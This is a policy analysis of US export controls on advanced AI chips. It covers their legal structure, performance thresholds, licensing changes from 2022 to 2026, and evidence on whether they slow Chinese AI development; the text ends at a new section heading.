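# Export Controls on AI Chips: Their Purpose, Their Legality and the Effects of Changing Policy

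## How the United States controls exports of AI chips

Export controls require government permission to send certain goods, software or technology to certain places or users, or for certain uses. Since October 2022, the United States has applied them to advanced computing chips, such as Nvidia's H100 and H200, which can train and run advanced AI. China is the main target. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces the controls, has justified them on national security grounds from the start, saying that AI models trained on such chips could help China design weapons, speed up military planning and extend its surveillance.

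Two administrations have widened, suspended and loosened the controls at different times. Since August 2025 the government has also sought a share of the revenue from some of the sales it permits. Most of these changes replaced one part of an older legal system and left the rest in place, so describing them as a "ban" on chips, or as the end of one, tends to be misleading.

### The statute and the regulations

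The legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), the act gives the president power over "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military or similar applications. BIS exercises that power through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These include the Commerce Control List, which covers advanced computing chips under entry 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090. BIS refused a commenter's request to exempt computers that hold only a single 3A090 chip, because exporters could then avoid the control by building the chip into something larger.

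The EAR continue to apply to an item after its first sale. A shipment out of the United States is an export, a later shipment from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and a handover inside a foreign country is an in-country transfer. Any of the three may need a licence.

In a hypothetical order, a data-centre company in Tokyo with a parent company in Shanghai wants 1,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Nvidia designs the H200 in California, and a factory in Taiwan makes it. To find out whether it may ship the chips, Nvidia has to establish what they are, where they are going, who will use them and for what.

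### Whether US law reaches the chip

US law applies to the chips in this order even if they never enter the United States, because of the foreign direct product rule. A foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Advanced chip factories everywhere depend on American design software and manufacturing tools, so in practice the rule covers nearly every leading AI chip, including those from non-American designers. A separate test covers foreign-made goods that contain more than a minimal share of US content.

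The foreign direct product rule for advanced computing chips first applied to shipments bound for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended it to more countries in 2023, and added further foreign direct product rules in December 2024 in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule for advanced computing chips now applies worldwide. BIS kept that scope in November 2026, when it repealed most of the rule that had introduced it.

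### How the rules measure a chip

Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP). The formula appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule of October 2023:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and this step makes up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. Manufacturers count it as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2, so an exporter can multiply the datasheet's TOPS or teraflops figure by the bit length of the inputs. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from looking more powerful because it works on shorter, less precise numbers. For example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits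 and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800. If a chip's number formats give different results, the highest one counts.

For Nvidia's H20, a chip the company designed for China, and for the H200, the published 16-bit speeds give:

- H20: about 148 teraflops × 16 bits = about 2,370
- H200: about 989 teraflops × 16 bits = about 15,800

Both speeds are "dense" values, as the rule requires. Nvidia's datasheets often advertise a "sparse" figure twice as high, which a chip reaches by skipping zeros in data prepared for this purpose. An exporter who used the sparse figure by mistake would calculate about 31,700 for the H200.

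### What the 2022 and 2023 rules covered

The first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), controlled a chip only if it met two thresholds. One was a processing performance of 4,800 on an earlier version of the same measure. The other was for the speed at which the chip exchanges data with other chips, and ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's guide to the new entries, gives it as 600 gigabytes per second. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, so slow links should make a chip less useful for training.

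Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions. The company then sold China the A800 and H800, which were still above the computing-power threshold but had slower links. Within a year, BIS concluded that chips outside the rule could offer "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. It therefore dropped the link-speed test in October 2023, as the National Law Review noted, and the A800 and H800 came under control.

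The new rule added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. Without it a buyer could have assembled the same computing power from a larger number of small chips, each below the TPP line. The result was two tiers:

- 3A090.a, the most powerful chips: a TPP of 4,800 or more, or a TPP of 1,600 or more with a performance density of 5.92 or more.
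- 3A090.b, the next tier: a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt from both tiers if their TPP is below 4,800. This exemption covers most gaming hardware.

The H200's TPP of 15,800 is more than three times the level that puts a chip in the upper tier. The H20 falls just outside the lower tier. Its TPP of 2,370 is about one percent below 2,400, so it would be in that tier only if its density were 3.2 or more. A chip with that TPP stays below 3.2 if its die is larger than about 740 square millimetres. Nvidia used its full-size Hopper die, of about 814 square millimetres, with much of the computing capacity switched off, which gave a density of about 2.9. The H20 was legal, and Tech Policy Press, an online publication, describes it as one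 of Nvidia's "incremental workarounds". Commenters had complained that the 2022 measure was ambiguous, and BIS responded with one that engineers can calculate, so chip designers could also work out exactly how to stay below the thresholds.

TPP measures only a chip's arithmetic performance, not its memory bandwidth, which is how quickly it can read its own memory. Bandwidth matters a great deal when a trained model is answering users. BIS added a limit on memory bandwidth when it revised its policy on the H200 in January 2026.

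### Where the chip is going and who will own it

The EAR sort countries into groups. Country Group D:5 lists the countries under US arms embargo, including China, which here includes Hong Kong. The chip rules treat Macau in the same way. Groups D:1 and D:4 list countries that raise concerns about national security and missile technology. The 2022 rule required licences for advanced chips going to China, and BIS soon added Macau. The 2023 rule extended the requirement to all three groups, except for countries that are also in A:5 or A:6, which list closer partners. BIS made this change because it feared that chips would reach China through third countries. In November 2026 BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempted qualifying buyers with a US headquarters or a US parent.

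Nvidia needs a licence for the Tokyo order because the buyer's parent is in Shanghai. Since 17 November 2023 an exporter has needed a licence to send advanced computing chips to any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever that company operates. Without this headquarters test the order would need no licence, because Japan is one of the closer partners. BIS introduced the test after reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries.

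The headquarters test originally applied only if the exporter had "knowledge" of where the buyer was headquartered, a term that in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability. In January 2025 BIS moved the test for the upper tier of chips to a part of the regulations where liability is strict, so an exporter can break the law without knowing that its customer has a Chinese parent. BIS made this change in the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. When BIS stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025, exporters could not tell whether the headquarters test had lapsed with it. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS said that it had not, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. Crowell & Moring, another law firm, advises exporters to trace their customers' ultimate beneficial owners.

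The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also keeps an Entity List of organisations that need licences for items others can buy freely. In September 2025 it extended that treatment to affiliates of listed companies, but its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended that change from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026.

### What the buyer will do with it

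Some licence requirements depend on how an item will be used. The EAR restrict items intended for military end uses, certain supercomputers or the production of advanced chips. These restrictions can apply even when the item and its destination would not otherwise require a licence.

BIS long treated renting out computing power differently from exporting chips. In 2009 and again in 2014, it took the position that giving a customer remote access to a computer is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). If the Tokyo company had been Japanese-owned, it could have bought its 1,000 chips without a licence and rented them all to a client in Shanghai.

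Since 19 November 2026, such a sale has needed a licence if the seller knows that the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold also applies across data centres that operate as one system. Twelve million TPP is about 760 H200s, so the order for Tokyo would exceed it.

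### Licence requirements and review policies

When an export requires a licence, the exporter must apply for one, and BIS and the other reviewing agencies decide the application under a licence review policy. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse by default. Case-by-case review carries no presumption. The 2023 rule applied a presumption of approval to most buyers in D:1 and D:4 countries, and a presumption of denial to Macau, D:5 countries and companies with a headquarters or parent in any of those places. The Congressional Research Service reports that some lawyers describe a presumption of denial as "effectively barring" exports.

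Several of the most publicised reversals changed only the review policy. According to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the government would allow sales of the H200 to China in exchange for 25 percent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, if the exporter meets a list of conditions. Every H200 sold to China still needs a licence. The bureau expected about 100 more applications a year, since companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

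The new policy covers only exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau. Nvidia's order for Tokyo still faces a presumption of denial because of the Shanghai parent. The parent could, however, get case-by-case review if it ordered the same 1,000 chips for a data centre in Shanghai. The chips would first have to travel from Taiwan to the United States, because the policy does not cover direct shipments from Taiwan to China.

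If the government removed a licence requirement, exporters would no longer need to apply. Under a softer review policy they must still apply, and the government can refuse, attach conditions or leave the application waiting. Outsiders see little of this because the law generally requires BIS to keep licensing information confidential. A licence exception is a middle option that lets an exporter ship without an individual licence if it meets set terms. The 2023 rule created one for lower-tier chips and the most powerful consumer-grade chips. To use it for China, an exporter had to notify BIS and wait up to 25 days to see whether it objected.

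### How BIS can act quickly

ECRA exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposed rule and take comments before making it final. The agency often issues interim final rules, which take effect before the public has commented. In 2023, BIS defended this practice by arguing that delaying the first rule by six months would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts. It responded to public comments on that rule's chip provisions a year after the rule came out.

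BIS can act faster still, without publishing a rule, by sending a named company an is-informed letter that requires it to get a licence for a particular item or customer. Nvidia disclosed in April 2025 that the government had told it that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, although the chip's TPP was still below the published threshold.

### Main steps, October 2022 to November 2026

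The compliance date in the January 2025 entry comes from *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary of the AI Diffusion Rule by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | BIS issues the first controls on advanced computing chips for China; the chip entry takes effect on 21 October |
| 17 November 2023 | Revised thresholds, wider country scope and the headquarters test take effect |
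| 5 December 2024 | BIS publishes further foreign direct product rules |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, with compliance with most of it due from 15 May |
| April 2025 | The government informs Nvidia that the H20 needs a licence for China |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| August 2025 | News emerges of a deal to license H20 sales to China in return for a share of the revenue |
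| 30 September 2025 | BIS extends Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed companies |
| 10 November 2025 | BIS suspends the affiliates rule for one year |
| 8 December 2025 | President Trump announces that the government will permit H200 sales to China for a 25 percent payment |
| 14 January 2026 | President Trump imposes a 25 percent import tariff on H200-class chips, with broad exemptions for domestic use |
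| 15 January 2026 | BIS moves H200-class exports to China to case-by-case review |
| 31 May 2026 | BIS confirms that the headquarters test remains in force |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS's interim final rule on remote access takes effect, adds five countries to the licence requirement and repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

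## The national security case and the evidence for it

The security case for the controls is a chain of three claims. If Chinese developers can get fewer advanced chips, they will have less computing power. With less computing power, they will build weaker AI models, or equally good ones later. Weaker or later models will leave China's armed forces, intelligence services and hackers less capable than they would otherwise be. Some people argue, also on security grounds, that selling China slightly older chips would weaken it more than refusing to sell.

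### What the controls are for

When BIS announced the first controls in October 2022, it cited China's use of advanced chips for military purposes and to "commit human rights abuses". Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, had described a broader aim, saying the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

The January 2026 rule, which opened case-by-case review for the H200, focused mostly on keeping the United States ahead of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited the need to maintain American "technological superiority" and wrote that the rule's conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. One condition caps shipments to China at half the number shipped to US customers. This reasoning implies that a sale does no harm as long as the United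 States stays ahead.

Ten months later the agency tightened the controls again by limiting remote access, although it reviews applications under the new limit case by case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to "undermine the ability" of Chinese companies to train advanced models on American chips. Its examples of the danger are weapons of mass destruction, better conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and cyber-disruption, theft of algorithms, and disinformation. They do not include human rights abuses, which were prominent in 2022. The rule exempts the recommender systems of online shops and social media companies because they "do not pose the same national security threat".

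These aims require different evidence. The gap between American and Chinese models measures success if the goal is an American lead. But if the goal is to keep particular weapons or cyber tools out of Chinese hands, a gap of a few months matters little once a Chinese model is capable enough to develop them.

### How much computing power China has

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, and that new capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the sevenfold gap between the two countries amounts to a lag of a little over two years. If the shares held steady, China was adding roughly as much capacity in late 2026 as the United States had added in autumn 2024.

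This large gap is consistent with the claim that the controls have left China with less computing power. But the figures count chips by location, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count as Malaysian. American companies have also spent far more than Chinese ones on data centres, so part of the gap would exist even without the controls.

China's own production has not filled the gap. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, would make at most 200,000 of them that year. Some industry estimates were several times higher, partly because Huawei had stockpiled chip dies made in Taiwan. Huawei's main product at the time, the Ascend 910C, ran at about 780 teraflops with 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of about 12,500. It had four-fifths of the H200's TPP and about two-thirds of its memory bandwidth. At Kessler's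 upper limit, Huawei's 2025 output would have matched the arithmetic performance of about 160,000 H200s.

Huawei's September 2025 roadmap showed no quick improvement in individual chips. The Ascend 950, planned for 2026, has a stated speed of one petaflop at 8 bits, or a TPP of 8,000. This is lower than the 910C's TPP because the 910C joins two dies in one package. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them, which takes more electricity and more dies. China has plenty of electricity but is short of dies, and much of the shortage is due to separate US controls on chipmaking equipment and advanced memory. Ending the controls on finished chips entirely would therefore leave Huawei's main constraint in place.

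### Restricted chips that reached China anyway

In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, presents the two statements together. Researchers still disagree on how much smuggling occurs.

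*No Red Flags*, by the industry analysts SemiAnalysis (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), gives the largest recent estimate, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each chip uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers, networking and cooling, that is about a million chips of the H100's generation, or somewhat fewer from newer generations.

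Part of the evidence from Nanos and colleagues is a mismatch in public trade statistics. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records the first place it shipped the server to. China reports importing 75 times the value of Taiwanese-made servers that Taiwan reports shipping there. Such mismatches are normal, and the trade category also includes ordinary, unrestricted servers, so the researchers also looked at price. Some of the trade averages between $350,000 and $450,000 a unit, a price only AI servers reach.

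The trade figures show at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, this would be about 220,000 chips, or a third of a gigawatt. Most of the 1.5 gigawatts must therefore come from earlier years or from SemiAnalysis's private data, which outsiders cannot check and which the company sells to subscribers. The trade figures make it very hard to believe that diversion is small, but they don't establish the 1.5-gigawatt total.

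Earlier estimates were lower and covered shorter periods. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. More recently, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald 2026) cited a press report, based on two people's account, that a single network had moved about 240,000 banned chips worth at least $7.5 billion. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s, one-sixth of that network's alleged total, have entered mainland China legally since the US government began to allow those sales.

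Grunewald concludes that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely in data centres abroad together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Remote use was generally legal until November 2026, so some of this computing power reflects a gap in the rules, which BIS has now tried to close, rather than a failure of enforcement.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion but is harder to weigh. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found signs of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200's, in Chinese models. BIS has never opened that generation to case-by-case review for China. Grunewald also cites Chinese financing documents that describe Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, as renting banned Nvidia servers inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents.

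If Grunewald's estimate is right, the controls have reduced China's computing power by much less than their text implies, but they could reduce it considerably more if BIS enforced them fully, since almost half of China's supply would be at risk.

### What Chinese developers say about the shortage

Several Chinese developers have complained of a lack of chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and that money had never been an issue. In its December 2025 technical report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek said the model had narrower knowledge of the world than its leading American competitors because it had been trained with less computation. Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could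 put enormous amounts into research.

*China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. This is better evidence of a computing shortage than any statement, because a company does not lightly turn away paying customers. Moonshot also announced that it would publish K3's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone with enough hardware could run it. Krywko points out that this lets a developer with few chips spread its model on other companies' computers.

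All these developers produced models close to the best in the world despite a shortage of chips.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models measure how long ago an American model reached the level of today's best Chinese model. Many of them compare open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones. This roughly approximates a comparison of China with the United States, because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

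*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores models from different periods on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten its score. Epoch AI uses its own Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) draws on data from the evaluation group METR, which measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Two other estimates cover only cybersecurity: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from Epoch AI.

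| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese models with the US frontier | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open-weight models with best closed models | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open and closed models by length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro with public closed models | 93 days |
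| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

The choice of method changes these numbers by weeks or months. Companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst can compare it with the American model that scored just above it, the one that scored just below it, or a smooth line through all the American scores. Raschka uses the model just above, which tends to understate the lag because American developers passed the Chinese score before they released that model. Raschka also warns that American labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

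The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because 29 days had passed and no better open-weight model had appeared.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that because benchmarks go out of date, no fixed set of them can track the gap over several years. Scores can also make a gap look smaller than it is. According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford's AI Index found the top American and Chinese models only 2.7 percent apart in performance, which its summary called near parity. Over the same period, Epoch AI measured a lag of about four months.

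The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones shows no clear trend. Epoch AI earlier estimated the average lag at three months, slightly less than the figure for 2026. In AISI's cyber tests, the lag shrank from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. In Mozilla's data, the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in less than a year, but few such forecasts have held up. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts in July 2026 thought K3 could narrow the gap within "weeks", but on Raschka's measure K3 was 95 days behind at launch.

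### Whether fewer chips mean weaker models

China is two years behind in chips but only between three and seven months behind in models. If computing power alone determined how good a model is, the gap in models would also be about two years. Something other than computing power must be making up most of the difference.

Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with 6.6 × 10²⁵. The models score 148 and 150 on Epoch AI's index, a difference well within the margin of error. By these estimates, Moonshot reached about the same level less than six months later with about one-eleventh of the computation. Epoch AI marks its figure for GPT-5 as speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different.

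Some of that saving comes from ordinary progress in how models are designed and trained. Some comes from following other developers. A company that trains on a stronger model's answers, or knows from others' work which approach succeeded, can skip many failed experiments. It therefore needs fewer chips, but this does not by itself show that it could take the lead.

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, gave new evidence on this in December 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms had dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. He reported that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates of this figure had usually been too high. The figure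 may not hold for other companies, since Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In a discussion under backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, the commenter Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic's strongest models could have used more, because the claim covers only "most" of them.

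An H200 running at 40 percent of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If one company had all 40,000 of the H200s that Grunewald believes China has received under licence in a single cluster, it could complete 10²⁶ operations in about ten weeks. It could repeat the training of Kimi K2.5 in about four days. Smugglers have brought in more than 40,000 chips on any of the estimates above. The controls probably cannot keep a well-organised Chinese company from training a model that takes 10²⁶ operations. BackslashN drew a similar conclusion about international agreements that would limit AI by monitoring large computing clusters.

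Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and Anthropic's spending supports his view. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million H200-hours, which at $2 an hour costs $140 million, or less than 2 percent of that quarter's spending. Nearly all the rest must have gone to other runs, experiments and serving customers.

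The experiments are where better algorithms come from. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this in which the rate of progress in software is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

Labour here includes work that AI systems do. A lab with the same labour as a competitor but one-seventh of its computing power would progress at about 42 percent of the competitor's speed. The exponents are a modelling choice, and nobody has fitted them to Chinese labs. But the formula helps explain why a shortage of chips could hold China back even though no single model needs very many. It also suggests that Chinese labs would find fewer new methods themselves and depend more on copying. That fits Epoch AI's finding that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States.

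The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of this step in the argument than the one in the rules. Having fewer chips reduces the number of experiments China can run and users it can serve, and probably delays its models somewhat, but it doesn't necessarily prevent China from training an advanced model.

### From models to weapons and cyberattacks

The last claim, that weaker models make China less dangerous, has the least evidence. The best evidence for it comes from cybersecurity, where outsiders can test models directly.

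Barry's lag of six to seven months is longer than most general estimates, which suggests that Chinese models are relatively weak in this field. They are still capable. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on security flaws in the Firefox browser that developers had fixed but whose fixes had not yet reached users. In a controlled setting, the model produced working attacks on six versions for roughly $1,000 each. An intelligence service could easily afford that, so a shortage of chips would hardly matter for this kind of task. It might matter for a campaign that runs thousands of AI agents at once, because each agent needs computing power for as long as it works.

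China's hackers also don't have to use Chinese models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign, carried out mostly by AI, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Anthropic's model Claude. An export control on chips cannot prevent that, since an American company already had the chips. The consultancy Booz Allen, which sells cyber services to the US government, describes a later case in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). It says that by mid-August 2026 suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous AI tools against several government organisations in an Asian country. It does not give enough detail to show which model or chips the attackers used.

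There is even less evidence on how the controls affect conventional military power. Reuters found in early 2024, from Chinese tender documents, that military bodies and state research institutes had bought restricted Nvidia chips since the controls began. These purchases count against Huang's argument in July 2025 that China's armed forces would not rely on American chips because Washington could cut them off at any time. But the purchases were small, in some cases a handful of chips. If the armed forces need only that many, a policy that works by limiting large quantities will not stop them. The controls could still affect them indirectly, by weakening commercial models that the military later adopts.

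The value of a three-to-seven-month delay depends on how fast AI advances. Armed forces take years to buy new equipment and learn to use it, and at that pace a few more months would make little difference. But if AI soon does most AI research itself, a lead of a few months could grow quickly, and the country that holds it might keep it. Supporters of strict controls tend to expect this faster progress, and much of the dispute about chips comes from disagreement over that forecast.

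### The argument for selling older chips

Huang and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser in 2025, share the aim of keeping the United States ahead but argue that refusing to sell chips works against it.

Critics argue that export controls help Huawei become a competitor to American companies. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving a large project to another chip takes months of skilled work. Few Chinese companies will do that work for Huawei's chips while they can buy decent Nvidia ones. When they can't, they have to switch, and each company that does finds faults in Huawei's software and helps to fix them. Their purchases also fund Huawei's next chip and give it a large home market in which to improve its products. Huawei can then, they argue, compete with American companies in the Gulf, South-East Asia or Africa.

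In May 2025 Huang called the controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. Sacks said the United States should not hand Huawei the entire Chinese market. In the investment commentary *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, Castellano (2026) applies the same reasoning to Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon, and suggests that a protected market may help them in a way that subsidies never could.

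The argument is also strategic. A country that depends on American chips is open to American pressure, and the supplier can estimate how much computing power that country has. If the chips on sale are a generation old, as the H200 is, the buyer stays behind. If Chinese companies can train strong models on smuggled chips, as the figures above suggest, the United States gives up revenue and influence by imposing strict controls and gets little in return.

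There is some evidence for this. DeepSeek's experimental model V3.2-Exp supported Huawei's chips from the day of its release in September 2025. Chinese developers had seen little reason to adapt their models to Huawei's chips while they could buy Nvidia's best products. Smuggling also supports the argument, because people who pay a premium and risk prosecution for Nvidia's chips evidently do not regard Huawei's as equal.

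But the plan needs Chinese customers to buy, and the Chinese government has discouraged them. In July 2025, weeks after Washington agreed to let H20 sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to answer claims that the chip contained a security flaw, which Nvidia denied. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the same agency had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. Reuters reported in November that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese chips. Sacks himself said in December 2025 that China seemed to be rejecting the H200 because it wanted to be independent in semiconductors. Grunewald counts 40,000 H200s since then, about a fifth of the maximum number of chips that Kessler thought Huawei could make in 2025. By early December 2026 Nvidia had halted all its licensed sales in China.

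Supporters of sales can reply that the controls themselves made Beijing determined to replace Nvidia's chips, by showing that Washington could cut the supply. Chinese companies had bought the chips without hesitation before October 2022. This is a fair point about the past, though China was already spending heavily on its own chip industry by then. It is a weaker argument for selling now, since Beijing will not forget that lesson because the United States offers an older chip under a licence it can withdraw. Dependence is supposed to give Washington leverage, but it does so only if Washington might one day cut the supply, and that possibility makes buyers look for another supplier.

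If Huawei can sell every chip it can make, an H200 sold to China adds to the country's total without reducing Huawei's sales. Moonshot's closed subscriptions suggest that demand in China exceeds supply. H200 sales would slow Huawei only if they led it or the state to invest less in future factories, and Beijing has made that investment a matter of policy.

### What each side needs to be true

The case for denial can hold despite some smuggling. It depends on the remaining shortage being large enough to slow research and on Huawei's production growing more slowly than American purchases of chips. The figures for 2025 and 2026 mostly support both claims. The case also depends on a delay of months making a difference, but there is no comparable evidence for that.

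The case for sales works only if the Chinese government lets its companies become dependent on Nvidia, which it hasn't done so far, and if Nvidia's sales replace Huawei's instead of adding to them. The case would be much stronger if Huawei made so many chips that it had to compete for customers, because Nvidia could then take real revenue from it, but by then China would need Nvidia far less.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, so any estimate of their effect is only as good as its guess about that. The most cited figure, how far Chinese models lag behind the frontier, is a poor guide. A lag of three months does not show that the controls caused it, because developers who can buy chips freely also lag. On 3 December 2026 the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure, almost twice as far as China's Kimi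 K3.1 Pro, even though Amazon can buy all the chips it can afford. European developers can also buy freely from Nvidia, and none of them has produced a frontier model since 2023.

It does not show that the controls failed, either. If Moonshot can match GPT-5 with about a tenth of the computation, it might have overtaken OpenAI with an equal amount, or it might have had less reason to economise and built a similar model at greater expense. Both possibilities fit the data, but the estimated effect of the controls is very large if we assume the first and almost nothing if we assume the second.

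The remote-access rule may provide a better test than any so far, because it should remove a known source of computing power at a known time. Data centres abroad that already serve Chinese companies on a large scale have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. If they lose those customers and Chinese models then fall further behind through 2027, that would give the case for denial some direct support. Even that result would be hard to interpret if Huawei's output rose sharply in the same year.

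## Licences as a source of revenue and a bargaining tool

Since 2025, the Trump administration has asked for money in return for export licences and used them to bargain with Beijing, first with the H20 and then with the H200. The security case can explain why the government would refuse a licence, but not why it would charge for one, because a payment to the Treasury does not make a chip any less useful to China's armed forces. Officials could, however, decide that a sale was safe enough to allow and still ask for money, or offer the sale to Beijing in return for something else.

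### The H20 and the 15 percent deal

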